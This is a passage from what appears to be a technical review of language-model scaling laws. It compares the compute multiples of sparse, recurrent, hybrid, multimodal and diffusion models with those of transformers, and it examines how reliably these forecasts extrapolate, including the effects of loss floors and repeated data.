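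The extended formula has an extra variable for expert size. When Sarkar and colleagues split the feed-forward block into smaller experts, the loss fell until each expert was a quarter of the block's width, then levelled off or rose slightly at an eighth. Fits to coarse and fine experts gave substantially different constants, so a multiple for "one expert in eight" applies only to a particular expert size and sparsity.

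### When FLOPs are the wrong budget

If FLOPs are the only limit, the best sparsity in both studies is the highest one tested. Sparsity that high is hard to use in practice because idle parameters still take up memory and sending tokens to experts on different chips takes time.

Abnar and colleagues address the memory problem by fixing the total number of parameters. The loss then has a minimum at an intermediate sparsity. Raising sparsity leaves fewer active parameters, so the model can train on more tokens but uses less compute on each. For models below about 500 million total parameters, the dense version was best at most budgets. The best sparsity rose with total size and, for a given size, generally fell as the compute budget grew.

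Sarkar and colleagues replace the FLOP budget with a fixed time on a particular cluster. To estimate the compute available to each design, they multiply the cluster's peak output by the fraction that a hardware model predicts the design can use. For four servers of Nvidia B200 chips running for five days, the FLOP-only rule picked a sparsity of 98.5% and a budget of 3.3×10^21 FLOPs, but the cluster could not deliver that many FLOPs to any model with a sparsity above 96%. When they gave each design only the tokens it could process in five days, the best sparsity moved inside the tested range, and its predicted loss was 0.031 nats lower than at 98.5%. In training runs with up to 250 billion total parameters, the ranking of designs by loss also reversed when they counted hardware time instead of FLOPs.

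A compute multiple of 3 or 6 for a sparse model therefore measures the saving in arithmetic operations. The saving in time or money is smaller, by an amount that depends on the cluster.

Models with equal loss can also differ in ability. On most tasks Abnar and colleagues tested, models with the same loss performed about equally well regardless of sparsity, but on reading comprehension, sparse models did worse than dense models with the same loss. Abnar and colleagues suggest that the sparse models' lower compute per token may be the reason.

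### Recurrent models and context length

The compute that attention needs per token grows with the length of the passage, or context. A recurrent network processes the text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size, so its compute per token stays constant. State-space models work similarly, and the best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. They compared it with transformers of about 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters at the Chinchilla rule's recommended number of tokens per parameter, so they did not search for Mamba's own best ratio.

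*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) used an isoFLOP design to compare transformers, Mamba and mixtures of the two, with five budgets from 2×10^19 to 4×10^20 FLOPs. It tested only four model sizes, from 100 million to 3 billion parameters, which leaves almost no way to detect a bad run.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) used a much denser grid. It compared transformers with xLSTM, a modern recurrent network that several of the researchers helped develop. They trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTM models, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and used five isoFLOP budgets from 6×10^18 to 6×10^20 FLOPs. They counted the FLOPs of attention and recurrence in full because 6ND would have hidden the difference they wanted to measure.

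With a context of 8,192 tokens, xLSTM had the lower loss at every budget. Its best models were also larger. The fitted sizes are

Transformer: N = 0.0023·C^0.575

xLSTM: N = 0.012·C^0.547

When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against model size, the compute-optimal transformers and xLSTMs fell close to a single line. If two compute-optimal models of the same size have the same loss, the ratio of their compute budgets is the compute multiple. A transformer with 100 million parameters is optimal at 3.24×10^18 FLOPs and an xLSTM of that size at 1.33×10^18, which gives a multiple of 2.4. At 2 billion parameters, near the top of the range, the multiple is 1.9.

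The transformer therefore seems to be catching up, by about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute. In a separate set of runs with 22 tokens per parameter, the loss exponents are 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM, which would also narrow the gap, by about 13% per tenfold increase. But the two size exponents differ by only 0.028, about the width of the confidence interval that Porian and colleagues gave for a similar transformer experiment.

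Results at other context lengths cast more doubt on the trend. Beck and colleagues repeated the experiment at 2,048 and 16,384 tokens and fitted separate laws for each length, using fewer budgets. Dividing the transformer's compute by xLSTM's at equal optimal size gives:

| Optimal model size | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
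| 2 billion | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The gap closes with size only at 8,192 tokens. At the other two lengths, the architectures' size exponents are almost identical and the multiple barely changes. Context length has a much clearer effect, at least between the shortest and longest contexts, as expected from the FLOP count. In a 1-billion-parameter transformer with 30 layers and a width of 1,536, attention adds about 10% to the rest of the compute at 2,048 tokens and about 80% at 16,384. This difference is enough to explain the 64% increase in the compute at which such a model is optimal. The corresponding increase for xLSTM is 11%.

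These multiples assume that equal size means equal loss at every context length, which Beck and colleagues showed most directly at 8,192 tokens. They trained both architectures with a recipe derived from one for xLSTM, although they tuned the learning rate at selected sizes. A recipe developed for transformers might have narrowed the gap somewhat.

### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

Recurrent networks compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary, which cannot store every detail of a long passage, so they are poor at looking up an exact earlier token. Hybrid models keep some attention layers for these lookups. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a transformer, a recurrent network called GDN, and a hybrid with one attention layer for every three GDN layers. The researchers trained each architecture at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and five token counts per size,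 from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. They then fitted a loss surface to each architecture's 35 results, instead of isoFLOP parabolas.

With all five constants free, the size and data exponents were 0.252 and 0.213 for the transformer and 0.226 and 0.219 for the hybrid, with overlapping confidence intervals. The researchers then set every exponent to 0.22 and refitted the other constants. The coefficient of the data penalty was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, and bootstrap intervals separated the two. Because the exponent is so small, the hybrid's 12% lower coefficient is equivalent to having about 1.8 times as much data, if the other constants are equal.

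*Olmo Hybrid* projects from its fits with free exponents that a transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid of the same size at 1 billion parameters, and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. These ratios compare token counts at a fixed model size, so they are not compute multiples between two frontiers. That the saving grows with size is less certain than the saving itself, because the growth depends on exponents that cannot be distinguished with the available data.

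Larger training runs partly test these predictions. At 7 billion parameters, the hybrid reached a loss of 2.14 nats on 5.5 trillion tokens and the transformer 2.17 on 5.9 trillion, both within 0.3% of the prediction. For a transformer with 32 billion parameters, the prediction was 1.7% too high. That error is larger than the 1.4% difference between the two architectures at 7 billion, so the projected savings for the largest models are rough estimates.

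### Rankings that change with scale

An architecture can lead at small budgets and fall behind at large ones. In 2022, Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures, including transformers, mixture-of-experts models and convolutional networks, and found that the best one could change with scale. The designs they studied differ from those in use now, but newer comparisons include similar reversals.

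In the *Olmo Hybrid* fits, the pure recurrent model has the lowest loss at small sizes, and the hybrid has the lowest at medium and large sizes. A test at a few hundred million parameters could therefore favour the wrong design for a 7-billion-parameter model.

*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) compares a standard transformer with a version that uses separate positions for storing information about the text and for predicting the next token. The standard model leads at low budgets, but its advantage shrinks steadily until the two compute-optimal frontiers cross at 2.1×10^20 FLOPs. At the largest budget, the modified version leads by 0.020 nats. This is not much more than the scatter of 0.014 nats in one of Wang and colleagues' single-seed runs, so the steady trend is stronger evidence than the final lead. The losses were also measured before learning-rate decay, which may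 not help both designs equally.

Not every ranking reverses. Sparse models beat dense ones at every budget Abnar and colleagues tested, and xLSTM led the transformer throughout Beck and colleagues' range. Reversals are most likely when the frontiers are close together, because a small difference in slope can then make them cross. For each pair of architectures, researchers have to measure whether an early lead lasts.

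### Different optima for text and images

The best model size can also depend on which kind of data researchers use to measure the loss. Wu and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models from scratch on text and on documents that combine text with images. They used six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, and added 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 multimodal tokens for every text token. They fitted separate isoFLOP curves to the losses on plain text and on the multimodal documents, counting for each curve only the compute spent on that kind of data.

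The model-size exponent for plain text stayed near 0.65 across mixtures. For multimodal documents it fell from 0.686 to 0.622 as their share rose, so at higher shares, relatively more of any increase in compute should go to data. The models never predict the images, so the multimodal loss covers only the words in those documents, and the optimum applies only to text that accompanies images.

The shift of 0.064 is small compared with the method's uncertainty. A follow-up study, *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), estimated the plain-text exponent in two ways from the same runs. IsoFLOP parabolas gave 0.649, and choosing the best point on the training curves at each budget gave 0.578.

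Models trained on mixtures of both kinds of data needed 4.7%, 9.8% and 16.9% more total compute to match the plain-text loss of a text-only model. These increases are smaller than the 10%, 20% and 30% of extra tokens, so training on the multimodal documents also helped reduce the loss on plain text.

In the follow-up, the researchers tested whether the images were responsible by training matched models with a blank placeholder in place of every piece of an image. The words, sequence length and compute stayed the same. The plain-text frontier hardly moved. Its size exponent was 0.645 instead of 0.649, and the loss on plain text changed by at most 0.13% in either direction. Any benefit to plain text must therefore have come mainly from the accompanying words.

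On the multimodal documents, removing the images raised the loss by 3.4% at the smallest compute budget and 8.1% at the largest, which was 24 times as large. The gap between the two training methods therefore widens with compute on these documents, although their compute multiple is about 1 on the other set of text.

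## Extrapolating to budgets nobody has measured

The isoFLOP comparisons described so far stop at about 10^21 FLOPs, while the largest training runs use hundreds of thousands of times as much compute. A developer choosing a training objective for a run of 10^25 FLOPs must rely on a forecast. A fitted frontier can produce a prediction for any budget, but measurements at a few small budgets determine its slope only roughly and its shape hardly at all.

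### Testing a forecast before relying on it

It is safest to extrapolate in stages:

1. Fit both frontiers without the largest budget. Write down the predicted losses, best model sizes and gap at that budget, with error bars.
2. Train a full isoFLOP curve for each objective at the held-out budget, using the same recipe and the same scoring.
3. Compare the measured losses, sizes and gap with the predictions.
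4. If the predictions hold, add the new budget to the fit and forecast a larger one. If they fail, change the formula or the recipe, and test the new version on another budget that the fit has not used.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) also recommends repeating runs with different seeds, and notes that a trend in the residuals can reveal a changing slope or floor before anyone commits a large budget.

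*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) follows this procedure closely. It compares two designs for models that handle text and images, one with a separate network for processing images and one without. The researchers fitted each design's loss on text to four budgets from 2×10^19 to 8×10^19 FLOPs. They then trained six or seven model sizes per design at 4×10^20 FLOPs, five times the largest fitted budget, to produce a complete isoFLOP curve for each. Both minima fell inside the range of sizes tested. The forecasts were off by −1.03% for the design without the image network and −0.87% for the other. The forecast of the gap between the designs was much better than the forecast of either loss, because the two errors differ by 0.16 percentage points, equivalent to about 3% of the compute on a frontier with an exponent near 0.06.

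A full held-out curve of seven autoregressive models at 3×10^20 FLOPs each would take 2.1×10^21 FLOPs, one and a half times as much as Wang and colleagues' whole main autoregressive grid. Holding out the largest budget already measured requires no new training, but it tests extrapolation over a shorter distance. In the worked example, the law fitted to four budgets predicted a loss 0.8% too low at the fifth.

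Researchers who fit a whole loss surface can test extrapolation in model size and in data separately. *Skaling* holds out the three largest model sizes, the three largest token counts for each remaining size, and seven runs that lie beyond the fitted range in both size and tokens. Large prediction errors on only the first group would suggest a problem with the formula's size term, and large errors on only the second would suggest a problem with its data term.

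### How the error in a multiple grows with distance

A fitted line is most certain near the centre of its data, and it pivots around that point when its slope changes. Suppose the difference between two objectives' exponents is wrong by δ. At d decades (factors of ten) beyond the centre, the predicted ratio of their losses is then wrong by a factor of

10^(δd)

The compute multiple is this ratio raised to the power 1/α, where α is the reference objective's exponent, so it is wrong by a factor of

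10^(δd/α)

The centre of Wang and colleagues' five budgets is about 2.5×10^19 FLOPs, so 10^25 FLOPs is 5.6 decades away. With α = 0.062 and δ = 0.005, the factor is about 2.8. If the forecast multiple is 5, the true multiple could be as low as 1.8 or as high as 14.

An error of 0.005 in the difference in exponents is quite possible with five budgets. For exactly scored masked diffusion, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0014, and the 95% interval extends about 0.0045 on each side. The table shows the factor for one standard error and for δ = 0.005.

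| Budget (FLOPs) | Decades from the centre | Factor for δ = 0.0014 | Factor for δ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.6 | 1.03 | 1.1 |
| 3×10^20 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 10^25 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 5×10^26 | 7.3 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

These factors are valid only if both frontiers are straight lines on logarithmic axes. Zhao and Ren draw a similar widening band for a single forecast and note that the band is valid only if the floor and the form of the law are correct. Estimating the floor adds uncertainty, because changing the floor also changes the best-fitting slope.

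### A held-out test of the diffusion gap

Wang and colleagues tested their laws at 3×10^20 FLOPs, three times their largest fitted budget. They trained autoregressive models and encoder-decoder block diffusion models with blocks of 16 and 32 tokens. To save compute, they trained only three sizes of each around the predicted optimum, and tried three ways of dividing the layers in each diffusion model. The table compares the best result of each type with the pure power law fitted to the five smaller budgets.

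| Model | Predicted loss (nats) | Measured loss (nats) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 2.223 | 2.247 | 1.07% |
| Block diffusion, blocks of 16 | 2.480 | 2.508 | 1.15% |
| Block diffusion, blocks of 32 | 2.517 | 2.544 | 1.07% |

All three models did worse than predicted. The autoregressive model only reached the loss that the law predicts for about 2.5×10^20 FLOPs, a sixth less compute than it used. The laws predicted the gaps between autoregressive and diffusion models much more accurately, at 0.257 and 0.294 nats compared with measured gaps of 0.262 and 0.297. Wang and colleagues conclude that whatever is wrong with the formula barely affects the gap.

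That is true of the gap in nats, but the compute multiple rose with the budget. At 3×10^20 FLOPs, the diffusion model with blocks of 16 reached 2.508 nats. On the fitted autoregressive frontier, that loss takes about 4.2×10^19 FLOPs, which is inside the measured range, so the multiple is about 7.1. The same method gives 6.0 at 6×10^19 FLOPs and 6.3 at 10^20. For blocks of 32, the multiple rises from 7.5 to 7.8 to 8.9 over the same three budgets. The fitted laws had predicted a slight fall, to 5.9 for blocks of 16 and 7.5 for blocks of 32.

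This increase is based on one new budget, one seed and three model sizes. A diffusion loss 0.5% lower would reduce the multiple by 8%. Still, the increase is the only direct evidence from these experiments on how the multiple changes beyond 10^20 FLOPs, and it suggests that the compute gap widens.

### What a floor does to the forecast

Wang and colleagues attribute the shared error to an irreducible loss that their main formula leaves out. If the real frontier flattens towards a floor, a straight line on logarithmic axes predicts losses that are too low, and the error grows the further the line is extrapolated. They refitted their laws with the same floor E for every kind of model. With E = 1.5 nats, the error at the held-out budget almost disappears for both diffusion models, while for the autoregressive model it shrinks to 0.007 nats and changes sign.

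This does not establish that the floor is 1.5. Floors from 1.2 to 1.8 fit the five budgets almost equally well, and Wang and colleagues do not use the held-out losses to choose among them, because those losses come from three sizes instead of a full isoFLOP curve. Testing more sizes might have found slightly lower losses, which would favour a lower floor. The training recipe could also explain part of the error. Every run used the same peak learning rate and batch size, and if those settings suit larger runs less well, all three losses would be too high.

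Extending the fits to 10^25 FLOPs shows how much the floor matters. Wang and colleagues make no forecast for that budget, so the figures that follow are this reference's own calculation from their published numbers. Without a floor, the two laws give:

Autoregressive: 40.95·(10^25)^(−0.0618) = 1.168 nats

Block diffusion, blocks of 16: 49.26·(10^25)^(−0.0634) = 1.281 nats

Raising the ratio of the losses to the power 1/0.0618 gives a compute multiple of about 4.5. The gap would be narrower than it was at 10^20 FLOPs.

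For E = 1.5, Wang and colleagues give exponents of 0.147 and 0.131 but not the coefficients. The held-out test supplies the missing numbers. Subtracting each error from the measured loss gives the fitted loss at 3×10^20 FLOPs, and subtracting the floor leaves 0.7535 nats for the autoregressive model and 1.0080 for diffusion. The budget of 10^25 FLOPs is 33,333 times larger, so the losses there are:

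Autoregressive: 1.5 + 0.7535·33,333^(−0.147) = 1.663 nats

Block diffusion, blocks of 16: 1.5 + 1.0080·33,333^(−0.131) = 1.758 nats

On this version of the autoregressive frontier, a loss of 1.758 nats takes about 4.4×10^23 FLOPs. The multiple is therefore about 22, and the gap would have widened more than threefold since 10^20 FLOPs. The same calculation for other floors gives:

| Floor E (nats) | Held-out error, autoregressive (nats) | Held-out error, diffusion (nats) | Autoregressive loss at 10^25 | Multiple at 10^20 | Multiple at 10^25 |
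|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.024 | +0.028 | 1.17 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 1.0 | +0.009 | +0.014 | 1.43 | 6.2 | 10 |
| 1.2 | +0.004 | +0.010 | 1.51 | 6.3 | 13 |
| 1.5 | −0.007 | 0.000 | 1.66 | 6.4 | 22 |
| 1.8 | −0.024 | −0.013 | 1.86 | 6.7 | 52 |

The choice of floor changes the multiple at 10^20 FLOPs by about a tenth and the multiple at 10^25 by more than a factor of ten. The held-out errors are evidence against both the top and bottom rows, which leaves a multiple of roughly 10 to 30 at 10^25. The pure power law also gives the least plausible losses, with the autoregressive model falling below 1.5 nats at only 1.7×10^23 FLOPs.

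The trend reverses because a large part of each loss may be a fixed floor. If that floor, E, is 1.5, it makes up 63% of the autoregressive model's loss at 10^20 FLOPs and 56% of the diffusion model's. The autoregressive model is reducing the part above the floor faster, but that part is a smaller share of its total, so its total loss falls more slowly in percentage terms, with a slope of 0.055 on logarithmic axes against 0.057 for diffusion. A pure power law fitted to the totals extends diffusion's slightly steeper slope indefinitely, whereas a law with a floor extends the trends in the parts above it, which the autoregressive model is reducing faster.

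The two forecasts differ much less in nats. At 10^25 FLOPs, the loss gap between the diffusion and autoregressive models is 0.11 nats without a floor and 0.09 with a floor of 1.5, compared with about 0.28 at 10^20. Close to a floor, the frontier is so flat that the diffusion model would need 22 times the compute to close even a 0.09-nat gap. A developer who can accept a small difference in loss might therefore find diffusion more attractive at this scale than the multiple suggests.

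### How past extrapolations turned out

Hoffmann and colleagues ran isoFLOP experiments at budgets up to 3×10^21 FLOPs and extrapolated the results to Gopher's budget of 5.76×10^23, which is about 190 times larger. Using three methods, they estimated that the best model size for that budget was between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained Chinchilla at the top of that range, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a collection of text datasets, and answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of academic exams, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

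This result confirms that Gopher's 280 billion parameters were too many for its budget. It doesn't show that 70 billion was the best size, since Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable models at that scale and no tests at intermediate budgets. The two models also differed in optimiser, tokenizer and data mixture. The best size seemed to grow more slowly at the largest measured budgets, so Hoffmann and colleagues warned that their law might still overestimate the best size for large models.

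The 2024 DeepSeek LLM paper reported that a curve fitted to small runs accurately predicted the losses of models with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters. By its account, this was an extrapolation to about a thousand times the compute. It tested a loss forecast more directly than Chinchilla did, though again for a single training objective.

Meta extrapolated even further in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from isoFLOP experiments with budgets of 6×10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs to a budget of 3.8×10^25, which is 3,800 times the largest one tested. The fitted scaling law predicted an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters. Nobody trained a second model at that budget for comparison, so the predicted optimum remains untested, and bias in the parabola fit may have affected it.

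Meta also forecast the large model's benchmark scores in two steps. The first predicted the likelihood of the correct answers from compute, and the second converted that likelihood into accuracy using an S-shaped curve. Meta fitted the second step partly to older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute than the scaling experiments used. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low.

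*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* reports the longest extrapolation test for diffusion. Von Rütte and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 25 million to 570 million parameters, then trained models of 3 billion parameters with 10^21 FLOPs and one of 10 billion with 10^22. The losses stayed close to the predictions at up to 50 times the largest fitted budget.

The most precise forecast comes from *Predict before you train* (2026), which studies a model for particle physics data rather than language. The researchers searched over learning rates and seeds, kept the best result for each model size and budget, and fitted a loss surface to those results. They used ten budgets, the largest of which was 3×10^18 FLOPs. They then trained five larger models at up to 113 times that budget, and the predicted losses were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most. Tuning every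 point probably helped, because poor tuning of the smallest models can make a frontier too steep.

| Forecast | Distance beyond the fit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3 times | Losses about 1.1% above the law, gaps within 0.005 nats |
| *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* | 5 times | Two losses off by about 1% in the same direction |
| *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* | 50 times | Loss close to the prediction |
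| *Predict before you train* | 113 times | Losses within 0.7% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 190 times | Smaller model beat Gopher, exact optimum untested |
| DeepSeek LLM | About 1,000 times | Loss close to the prediction |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 3,800 times | Model size untested, benchmark forecast slightly low |

The forecasting record is good, but teams are more likely to publish forecasts that succeeded. Most of the forecasts also cover only a single frontier. A loss forecast that is 1% off counts as a success in this table, but the same error in only one of two frontiers would change the compute multiple between them by about 17%. The forecasts of a gap between two methods extended only three to five times beyond the fitted budgets.

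A simple formula can extrapolate at least as well as a more flexible one. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark accuracy directly from compute, at up to 6.7 times the largest fitted budget. The average error was below 3 percentage points for both a simple power law and a broken neural scaling law, which has extra constants that let the curve bend. The simple law was slightly more accurate, and its accuracy depended less on which budgets the researchers left out of the fit. Extra constants can fit noise in the small runs, so a floor is worth adding only if there are enough budgets to estimate it.

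### Whether diffusion could overtake autoregressive models

Von Rütte and colleagues suggest that uniform diffusion will eventually catch up with masked diffusion as compute budgets grow. Its loss was 3.2% higher than that of masked diffusion at 10^18 FLOPs but only 1.7% higher at 10^21. On the masked diffusion frontier, those differences correspond to about 1.9 and 1.4 times as much compute. Uniform diffusion is the harder task because the model must also work out which tokens are wrong, and the authors suggest that it therefore needs a larger model.

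The gap shrank as forecast, but by less than expected. The fitted laws gave a gap of about 1.4% at 10^21 FLOPs, with uniform diffusion behind, but the measured gap was 1.7%. Those laws cross at about 2×10^23 FLOPs, while a trend drawn through the measured gaps of 3.2% and 1.7% reaches zero at about 3×10^24. A discrepancy of 0.3 percentage points therefore moves the predicted crossing to a budget more than ten times larger. Both losses are upper bounds, so some of the shrinking could come from a change in how loose each bound is.

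Their second conclusion is that diffusion might overtake autoregressive models at very large budgets because of a smaller irreducible loss. That would eventually outweigh any disadvantage in slope or coefficient, but the evidence for it is weak.

Von Rütte and colleagues compared their 10-billion-parameter uniform diffusion model with DeepSeek's published autoregressive trend instead of training autoregressive models themselves. That trend comes from different data and a different tokenizer. Their score also includes texts with some tokens already given, which makes the remaining tokens easier to predict. The score can therefore have a lower floor than an autoregressive likelihood even if the model is no better.

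Their own fits do not show that the floor is small either. When they added E to the loss law, most fits to smoothed data put it at or near zero, and they left it out of their main results. On unsmoothed data, the estimate was zero for masked diffusion and 0.59 nats for uniform diffusion. For a mixture with mostly masking noise, it fell from 0.59 to 0.26 when they counted FLOPs differently. A fitted floor of zero means only that the frontier did not visibly flatten over the measured range, since no amount of compute would let diffusion predict text perfectly.

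There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. A model's average NLL cannot fall below the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is, and neither can an upper bound on the NLL. If models trained with the two objectives predict the same text and have enough capacity, their losses should approach the same floor. Diffusion would have a lower floor only if something in the design or training of autoregressive models kept them from reaching the entropy, and nobody has measured such a barrier in these comparisons.

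The evidence so far does not show that diffusion will overtake autoregressive models on compute alone, although running out of new text could change the ranking. Von Rütte and colleagues found a loss exponent of 0.052 for uniform diffusion, the type that improved fastest in their study. From Nie and colleagues' plots, they read exponents of 0.063 for autoregressive models and 0.062 for masked diffusion. The two studies used different recipes, so only the two exponents from Nie and colleagues' plots are directly comparable, and they slightly favour autoregressive models. Wang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model with one recipe, and in their pure power laws every diffusion model improves slightly faster than the autoregressive one. However, when the fit includes a floor of 1.5 nats, that order reverses for block diffusion with blocks of 16, and the held-out test points to a widening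 gap in compute.

### The case for universal exponents

A theory that fixed the exponents in advance would remove much of this uncertainty. In their position paper *Neural Scaling Universality*, Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore argue that current language models have the same exponents regardless of the details of their architecture and data, and that only the coefficients, the constants multiplying the power laws, differ.

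Liu and Gore derive the exponents from three mechanisms:

- **Training time.** The last step of a language model, called softmax, turns scores into probabilities. Real text often has one very likely next token, and as the model's probability for that token approaches one, the signal for further learning fades. The loss due to limited training then falls with the cube root of training time, and so roughly with D^(−1/3).
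- **Width.** A network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap. The resulting error is inversely proportional to the width m.
- **Depth.** Most layers make similar small corrections, and their errors partly average out. The remaining error is inversely proportional to the number of layers, ℓ.

A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. With the best balance of width and depth, the two size penalties together fall as N^(−1/3). The loss formula then has α = β = 1/3, which makes the best size and the best number of tokens both grow as C^(1/2). Along the efficiency frontier, the loss is

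L = E + c·C^(−1/6)

where the coefficient c depends on the architecture, data and training recipe.

If two objectives follow this law with the same floor, setting their losses equal gives a simple multiple:

m = (c_X/c_Y)^6

If the two objectives share a scaling exponent, a coefficient 36% higher means about 6.3 times the compute for the same loss, whether the budget is 10^20 or 10^25 FLOPs. Any trend in that multiple at small budgets would come from noise, poor tuning or a wrong estimate of the loss floor. The best forecast for larger budgets would be the multiple measured within the tested range, and research on diffusion would need to focus on lowering its coefficient.

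The evidence for these exponents is fairly good for autoregressive transformers. Liu and Gore let the exponent for training time vary in fits to four models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The corrected data exponent for Chinchilla is also close, at 0.37. The Pythia results for width and depth are weaker because the models cover a limited range of sizes.

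Other theories derive the exponents from the data. If a model learns common or important patterns first, the loss depends on how quickly the remaining patterns become rarer and less useful. In some of these theories, the network's design can also change the exponent. Zhao and Ren give the example of a network for molecular modelling that treats rotated or shifted copies of a molecule as the same. This removes six dimensions from the problem and raises the exponent, so the advantage over an ordinary network grows with compute.

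It is unclear whether masked diffusion belongs in Liu and Gore's class. Their argument for the training-time exponent depends on targets with one very likely answer. A masked diffusion model often predicts tokens with most of the text hidden, so many answers are plausible. Liu and Gore suggest that flatter distributions like these make the exponent depend more on the data, but they do not test diffusion.

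Wang and colleagues' fits do not settle the question. With a shared floor of 1.6 nats, the exponent is 0.161 for the autoregressive model, close to one sixth, but only 0.141 for block diffusion with blocks of 16. Raising the floor to 1.8 increases the diffusion exponent to 0.167 and the autoregressive one to 0.203. No shared floor in their range gives both models an exponent of one sixth, although the difference could be an artefact because the fits use only five budgets and a single seed.

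A larger held-out test could distinguish these possibilities well before 10^25 FLOPs. For block diffusion with blocks of 16, the pure power laws predict a multiple of about 5.4 at 10^22 FLOPs, and the fits with a floor of 1.5 nats predict about 10.6. If the exponents are universal, the multiple should stay near the 6 or 7 measured so far. The test would require training a few diffusion models at 10^22 FLOPs, the budget of von Rütte and colleagues' largest run, and matching autoregressive models at only about 10^21 to 2×10^21 FLOPs each.

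## Conditions that change the ranking at larger scale

Extrapolating a fitted frontier assumes that large training runs differ from small ones only in scale, but they differ in other ways too. Developers with enough compute can run out of new text, may train with a different optimiser, and usually care more about what a model can do than about its loss. Any of these differences can change which of two methods ranks higher, even if both curves fit perfectly.

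### Repeated data and the diffusion crossover

The isoFLOP sweeps described so far use each token only once, which gets harder as compute budgets grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5×10^26 FLOPs would need about 41 trillion tokens, and masked diffusion would need several times more. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by 3%.

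Because a single-pass sweep increases compute and new text together, it can't show whether diffusion needs 16 times the compute or 16 times the data. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* by repeating the same text up to 800 times. They trained 100 autoregressive and 100 masked diffusion models, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of web text.

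The autoregressive models led at first. With 100 million tokens of training data, they reached their best loss of 3.71 nats after 50 passes and then overfitted. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 nats after 500 passes and showed no sign of overfitting. Its loss is an upper bound, so its true lead was at least 0.16 nats.

To measure how quickly repetition loses its value, Prabhudesai and colleagues used a formula that Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had introduced in 2023. It converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

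D′ = U + U·R·(1 − e^(−(P−1)/R))

U is the number of unique tokens, P is the number of passes, and R is a fitted constant. A larger R means that repetition stays useful for longer. The fits gave an R of about 31 for autoregressive models and about 500 for diffusion, which leads to these values:

| Passes through the data | Equivalent passes of new text, autoregressive | Equivalent passes of new text, masked diffusion |
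|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 26 | 48 |
| 100 | 31 | 91 |
| 500 | 32 | 317 |

In this formula, extra passes over the data can stop lowering the loss but never raise it, so the formula doesn't capture the overfitting in the autoregressive runs. It explains 98% of the variance in the diffusion losses but only 76% in the autoregressive ones.

Prabhudesai and colleagues then compared the two fitted laws to find the compute at which diffusion catches up:

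C ≈ 192·U^2.174

For 100 million unique tokens, the crossover is at 4.7×10^19 FLOPs, about 16,000 times the compute that is optimal for that much text under the Chinchilla rule. For 10 billion tokens, it is at 10^24. If the law still held at 5×10^26 FLOPs, diffusion would be better only with fewer than about 170 billion unique tokens, whereas the optimum under Meta's scaling law for Llama 3 was 16.55 trillion tokens at a smaller compute budget. This is a very long extrapolation from datasets of at most 100 million tokens, but it suggests that the crossover matters more for scarce data, such as medical records or robot logs, than for general web text.

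Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same crossover with more data. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens in total, of which between 0.5 billion and 96 billion were unique. Diffusion overtook autoregressive training on benchmarks when the data contained up to about 1.5 billion unique tokens, which meant at least 64 passes over it. With more unique tokens, no crossover occurred before training ended. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens performed about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion.

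Model size and data quality also moved the crossover. With 1 billion unique tokens and models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, the crossover came earlier for larger models, because large autoregressive models overfit sooner. Higher-quality text delayed it slightly.

In their largest test, Ni and colleagues trained two models of 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code, for about 150 passes. The diffusion model took the lead early in training on the coding benchmark MBPP, but on HumanEval it did so only near the end. Each run used about 1.5×10^22 FLOPs, roughly 70 times less than the crossover point predicted by Prabhudesai and colleagues' law for that much data. The two results are not directly comparable, because the law concerns the lowest loss at any model size, while Ni and colleagues compared benchmark scores at one size.

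Diffusion models learn more from limited data by using more compute. Ni and colleagues estimate that their diffusion models need over 100 times the training FLOPs of autoregressive models to reach their best performance.

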